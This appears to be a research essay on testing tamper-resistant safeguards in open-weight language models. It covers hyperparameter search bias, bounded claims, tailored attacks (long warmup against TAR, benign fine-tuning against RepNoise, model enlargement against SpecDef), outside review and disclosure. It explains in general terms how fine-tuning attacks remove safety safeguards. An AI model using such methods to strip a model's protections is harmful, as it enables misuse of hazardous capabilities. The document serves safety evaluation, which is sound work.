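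Inflation can also make a safeguard that held completely look as if it had partly failed. WMDP-Bio has 1,273 questions. If 40 attacked models all guess at random, the best of them will score about 27.6% on average, compared with the 25% expected from a single model. On a subset of 200 questions, the best will score about 31.6%, which a tester could easily mistake for partial recovery. Scoring that model on the remaining 1,073 questions would show whether the recovery was real.

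The bias does the most damage when safeguards are compared. Suppose two safeguards both allow a true score of 0.80. A tester who makes 40 runs against one and five against the other will report best scores of about 0.843 and 0.823, and the 0.02 difference comes entirely from the number of runs. Scoring one model on fewer questions also inflates its best score, because its scores are noisier.

Even with equal search budgets, noise in the scores can make a safeguard look more effective than it is. An undefended model may have 20 configurations that all reach 0.80, while the defended model has only one. With noise of 0.02, the expected best measured scores are about 0.837 for the undefended model and 0.80 for the defended one. The safeguard appears to reduce the worst case by nearly 0.04, although it has only made the strong attack harder to find. Scoring the best run from each model on new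 questions removes this spurious gap.

When developers tune a safeguard's own settings, the bias favours the safeguard, because they keep the setting with the lowest measured harmfulness after an attack. If 30 settings all allow a true score of 0.40 and the noise is 0.02, the lowest measured score will be about 0.36. Hossain and colleagues chose among 30 settings in this way for Booster and TAR-V. They then ran a new search for attacks on the chosen model, which was a partial check, but nothing in their description suggests that it used different harmful requests. A developer who tunes a safeguard needs test questions that neither the tuning nor the attacker's search has used.

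## What may be claimed when no attack in the search succeeds?

If every attack fails, the tester may claim that the safeguard withstood those attacks, or that a search of a stated size found none that broke it. Neither finding shows that the model resists fine-tuning in general. That broader claim needs support from people who study how the safeguard works and design attacks against it, preferably people who didn't build it.

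### Three claims and the evidence for each

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The safeguard resisted these 26 configurations | A score for every configuration, several seeds for each, and the same attacks succeeding on the undefended model |
| A 200-run search of this space found no successful attack | The ranges, the sampling method, all 200 scores, and a definition of success chosen before the search |
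| The model resists fine-tuning | A limit on the attacker's resources, a search of what such an attacker could do, and failed attempts by skilled people who studied the safeguard |

A list of failed configurations doesn't show that neighbouring settings would also fail, as the attack with a longer warmup demonstrated for TAR. A random search of a stated space supports a stronger claim. If 40 randomly sampled configurations all fail, we can say with 95% confidence that successful attacks occupy at most 7.2% of that space.

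Even so, an attacker with the same budget may beat the best score in a search. Suppose the tester makes n runs and an attacker makes m, all drawn at random from the same hyperparameter space. If no two scores tie, each of the n + m runs is equally likely to be the strongest, so the attacker beats the tester's best score with probability m/(n + m). With 40 runs each, the probability is 50%. An attacker with 360 runs beats a 40-run search 90% of the time. The improvement may be tiny, but the tester can't know that from the failed search alone.

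The verdict also depends on what counts as success. In TAR's original test, accuracy on hazardous biology questions was about 45% after one attack. A tester who defined success as 60% accuracy would count that attack as a failure, so the report should give the highest score along with the verdict.

An unqualified claim that a model resists fine-tuning is probably false for every model, since Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any safeguard. Readers could also easily mistake it for a claim about tampering in general. Casper and colleagues list other ways to weaken a model's safety, including merging it with another model and storing its weights less precisely, and note that researchers have not yet tested these adversarially against tamper-resistance methods. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* shows that two safeguards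 built to resist fine-tuning can fail against attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

The burglary rating cited by Qi and colleagues (15 minutes against an expert with common tools) is a good pattern for a bounded claim. In a tampering test, the search space corresponds to the tools and the search budget to the 15 minutes. The expert is the part that published tests most often lack, because a program that samples learning rates has no idea how the safeguard works. A claim with all three parts might read like this (the numbers are invented):

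> In 200 random runs of up to 2,000 steps, using at most 1,000 harmful examples, the most harmful model scored 0.12 on new questions. The same search on the undefended model reached 0.85. Two engineers who knew how the safeguard worked then spent 40 hours attacking it and reached 0.15.

People tend to leave out a claim's limits when they repeat it. The abstract of *Deep Ignorance* gives the length of its attacks but not the single learning rate they used. In a later summary, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that helped to run the study, wrote that filtering can be over ten times more effective against adversarial fine-tuning than defences added after training. That sentence states no limit on the attack, yet a slightly higher learning rate broke one of the filtered models. The result also doesn't necessarily extend to other kinds of model. In October 2026, UK AISI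 reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

### What happened to defences for image classifiers

Many claims that image classifiers are robust to attack have already failed. An attacker can change a photograph's pixels too slightly for people to notice and still make the classifier mislabel it. The standard attacks find such changes by following the gradient, much as fine-tuning does, but they adjust the picture instead of the weights.

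In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or a processing step that has no gradient. Standard attacks failed because they had no useful gradient to follow, even though pixel changes that would fool the model still existed. The researchers averaged over the randomness or replaced the step with a smooth approximation, which broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly. TAR's enormous early gradients obstruct attacks in a similar way.

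Developers then began to design attacks against their own defences, but this did not solve the problem. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences, most of which their developers had already tested with such attacks.

Another remedy was to remove some of the tester's choices. The standard image attack needs a step size, and a tester who set it badly by hand could make a weak classifier look robust. In AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, the gradient-based attacks start with large steps and shrink them when progress stalls. The package combines these with other kinds of attack, and when Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published classifiers, nearly all were less robust than their developers had reported. In TamperBench, a program rather than the tester picks the learning rate, but each rate needs a new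 run, whereas AutoAttack adjusts the step size within a single attack.

Qi and colleagues cite this history as a warning to people who build tamper-resistant models, and say image defences still regularly fail in the same way. One of their examples is a 2024 paper in which Carlini, one of Qi's co-authors, broke a defence by fixing one line of code.

Tamper-resistant models are only partly comparable to defences for image classifiers. A defence for an image classifier has failed if a tiny change to the picture still fools it, and finding that change usually takes little compute. A tamper-resistant model can be useful even if an attack eventually succeeds, provided the attack takes enough data, skill or compute. The history of image-classifier defences is therefore a strong reason to doubt that a failed standard attack shows a defence works, but a weaker reason to think that all work on tamper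 resistance will fail.

### Attacks designed for one safeguard

When every attack fails, a search program has little information for choosing what to try next, and it can't add a setting that the tester left out. A person can read the paper describing the safeguard, look at the loss curves, and ask what the method depends on.

Qi and colleagues found their long-warmup attack on TAR in this way. They also tested the RepNoise developers' explanation that their method removes the information needed to answer harmful questions. If it did, training on unrelated harmless text could not bring that information back. But when they fine-tuned the defended model on just 100 harmless examples, much of its ability to answer harmful questions returned. A search over learning rates with a fixed set of harmful data would never have included this test, however many runs it had.

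The same goes for SpecDef, which an attacker can bypass by enlarging the model. In all three cases, the original search space did not include the change that made the attack work, so more runs would not have helped.

Real attackers can often learn how a safeguard works, because researchers publish most of these methods, often with code, and anyone can study the released weights for as long as they like. Qi and colleagues therefore argue that a claim of adversarial robustness requires attacks built for the particular defence. Developers who expect only careless users or customers fine-tuning for ordinary purposes can make a narrower claim without building such attacks.

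A failed expert attack is harder to interpret than a failed random search, because there is no formula for converting 40 hours of expert work into a confidence limit. The strength of the evidence depends on who tried, what they knew and what they attempted. A short description of the failed attempts is therefore more useful than the number of hours, and it helps the next tester avoid repeating them.

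### Who should run the search

Casper and colleagues observe that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while outside testers find that the best safeguards resist around several hundred steps. These figures are in different units, so the size of the gap depends on the batch size. Training on 10,000 examples takes only 156 steps at a batch size of 64, in which case there may be no gap, but 2,500 steps at the batch size of 4 used in the RepNoise attacks. Hossain and colleagues, citing an earlier version of Casper and colleagues' paper, give both figures in steps, which makes the disagreement look larger. For TAR, at least, the gap was real, because its developers cut their own claim from thousands of steps to hundreds.

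Developers find fewer weaknesses for ordinary reasons. They have tuned the safeguard against the attacks they know about, and they have little incentive to keep searching once the results look good. Outside testers have the opposite bias, because a team that fails to break a safeguard has less to publish. Published outside results may therefore make safeguards look weaker than they are on average.

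Outside testing is most useful before release, but at that stage it depends on the developer's permission. For example, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods OpenAI used to fine-tune gpt-oss for dangerous abilities. The reviewers worked from a draft paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on another OpenAI model, and ran no attacks themselves. OpenAI would consider only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI counted nine as adopted.

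The review improved the study. For example, METR asked for more checks on a test of biology protocols, and OpenAI fixed a version that had overstated scores and retested all the models. METR also asked for refusal rates before and after the attack, so that readers could tell whether a model failed a question because it refused or lacked the ability. But none of METR's six most urgent recommendations concerned learning rates, seeds or the number of runs.

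METR also asked what result would have counted as a dangerous level of ability. OpenAI answered that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but did not share them, so outsiders can't check whether it set them before seeing the scores. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft of the study. METR's review was a real outside check, but a much weaker one than letting another team choose and run its own attacks.

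It would be better for the developer to provide the compute and early access, and for outside testers to choose the attacks without showing them to the developer first. The developer's own search would still be worthwhile, because it can cover many more configurations than most outside teams can.

### What developers and official bodies ask for

There appears to be no official minimum amount of search. Casper and colleagues, who include several UK AISI researchers, write in the August 2026 version of their paper that nobody has yet established a standard procedure for tampering evaluations. As far as they know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

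OpenAI wrote in the gpt-oss model card that a rigorous assessment should cover a "reasonable range" of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, but it did not define that range in settings or runs. Wallace and colleagues, who carried out the tests, assumed an attacker with a seven-figure budget. They don't report in the main text how many configurations they tried, and they describe their search for settings that removed refusals as "mild hyperparameter tuning".

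That was enough for its immediate purpose, because refusals fell to nearly zero while general ability held up. It gives weaker support to the conclusion that the fine-tuned model stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk, since a poorly tuned attack would also leave a model below it. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the model's highest possible ability. They cite limited training data, simple tools and the choice of training method as reasons, but not hyperparameters.

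In 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of the US standards agency NIST, published *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a second public draft of voluntary guidelines. According to NIST, this draft added an appendix on ways to evaluate models. The chapter on the main challenges warns that safeguards are often brittle, that methods for testing them are at an early stage, and that an organisation may be unable to simulate a malicious actor's time, resources and expertise. These are good reasons to state a test's limits, but the chapter sets no minimum search that would make a test adequate.

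UK AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from February 2025, proposes five principles that form a step-by-step plan. Three months later the institute published *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. A tampering search can be one piece of evidence in a safety case. The developer would still have to justify the size of the search, and the argument would fail if the developer treated a claim about 40 runs as a claim about every attacker.

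### What the report should disclose

In their checklist for evaluations, Qi and colleagues give developers a choice: explore all the relevant fine-tuning settings thoroughly, or narrow the claim to what the tests cover. Readers can judge which of these a developer has done only if the report includes:

- every setting that varied, with its range and scale, and the values of the settings that stayed fixed
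- the sampling method, including the software version and which runs were random
- the number of runs, including crashes and runs that broke the utility constraint
- the seeds, and whether they changed the order of the training examples
- the rule for choosing the best run, and whether the final score came from new questions
- the compute for the whole search and for the strongest attack
- the score of every run, on both harmfulness and general ability
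- the result of the same search on the undefended model
- the attacks that the developers used while building the safeguard
- any attacks designed for this safeguard, and what the testers knew about it

Crashes reduce the effective size of the search. If a machine fault ended 15 of 40 random runs early and the attack failed in the other 25, the upper limit on the share of the search space where the attack would succeed rises from 7.2% to 11.3%. A tester who reported only "40 runs, no successes" would overstate the evidence.

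The full set of scores is more informative than the maximum. Suppose two 40-run searches, each against a different safeguard, both have a best StrongREJECT score of 0.30. In the first, 15 runs scored between 0.27 and 0.30, which suggests that attacks of this kind level off at about 0.30. In the second, one run scored 0.30 and the other 39 scored below 0.05, so the search may have only just reached a range of hyperparameters where attacks work. The second search needs more runs with hyperparameters close to those of the 0.30 run before anyone makes a claim about that safeguard.

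Most of this takes little extra work, because the software already records the information. The TamperBench toolkit, for instance, defines all attack settings explicitly and stores the results, and its code is public. Only the testers can supply the account of what they knew and what they tried by hand.

### Whether published settings help attackers

Publishing the strongest configuration saves an attacker the search, which is a real drawback, especially for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In ordinary software, a researcher who finds a weakness can keep it private until the company has issued a fix. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far such practices could help with AI safeguards. These practices help less once a model's weights have been released, because a fix does not change the copies that attackers already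 have.

If developers keep the attack settings secret, however, other researchers can't tell whether an attack failed because the safeguard is strong or because the attack was badly tuned. Others found both errors in the tests of RepNoise and TAR because the developers had released their models, code and configurations. Learning rates and warmup lengths are also well known to people who train models. An attacker with a modest budget could rediscover most of the settings, but a reviewer without access to them would have to trust the developer's claims.

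Researchers have differed in how much they disclose about their attacks. Qi and colleagues published their configurations and code for attacks on two small research models. Wallace and colleagues, who worked with a far more capable model, only outlined their method and kept the altered weights private. They judged that the outline gave attackers little help and that openness about the process was worth the remaining risk. Both choices seem reasonable, since the more capable model could do much more harm.

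Developers have little reason to withhold the settings of a failed search, because none of them broke the model. An attacker who reads them learns mainly which settings to avoid, while a reviewer can spot a missing warmup or a learning-rate range that is too narrow. Developers have more reason to withhold harmful training data and settings that break a highly capable model. They can share those privately with trusted testers and still publish the search space and the scores.
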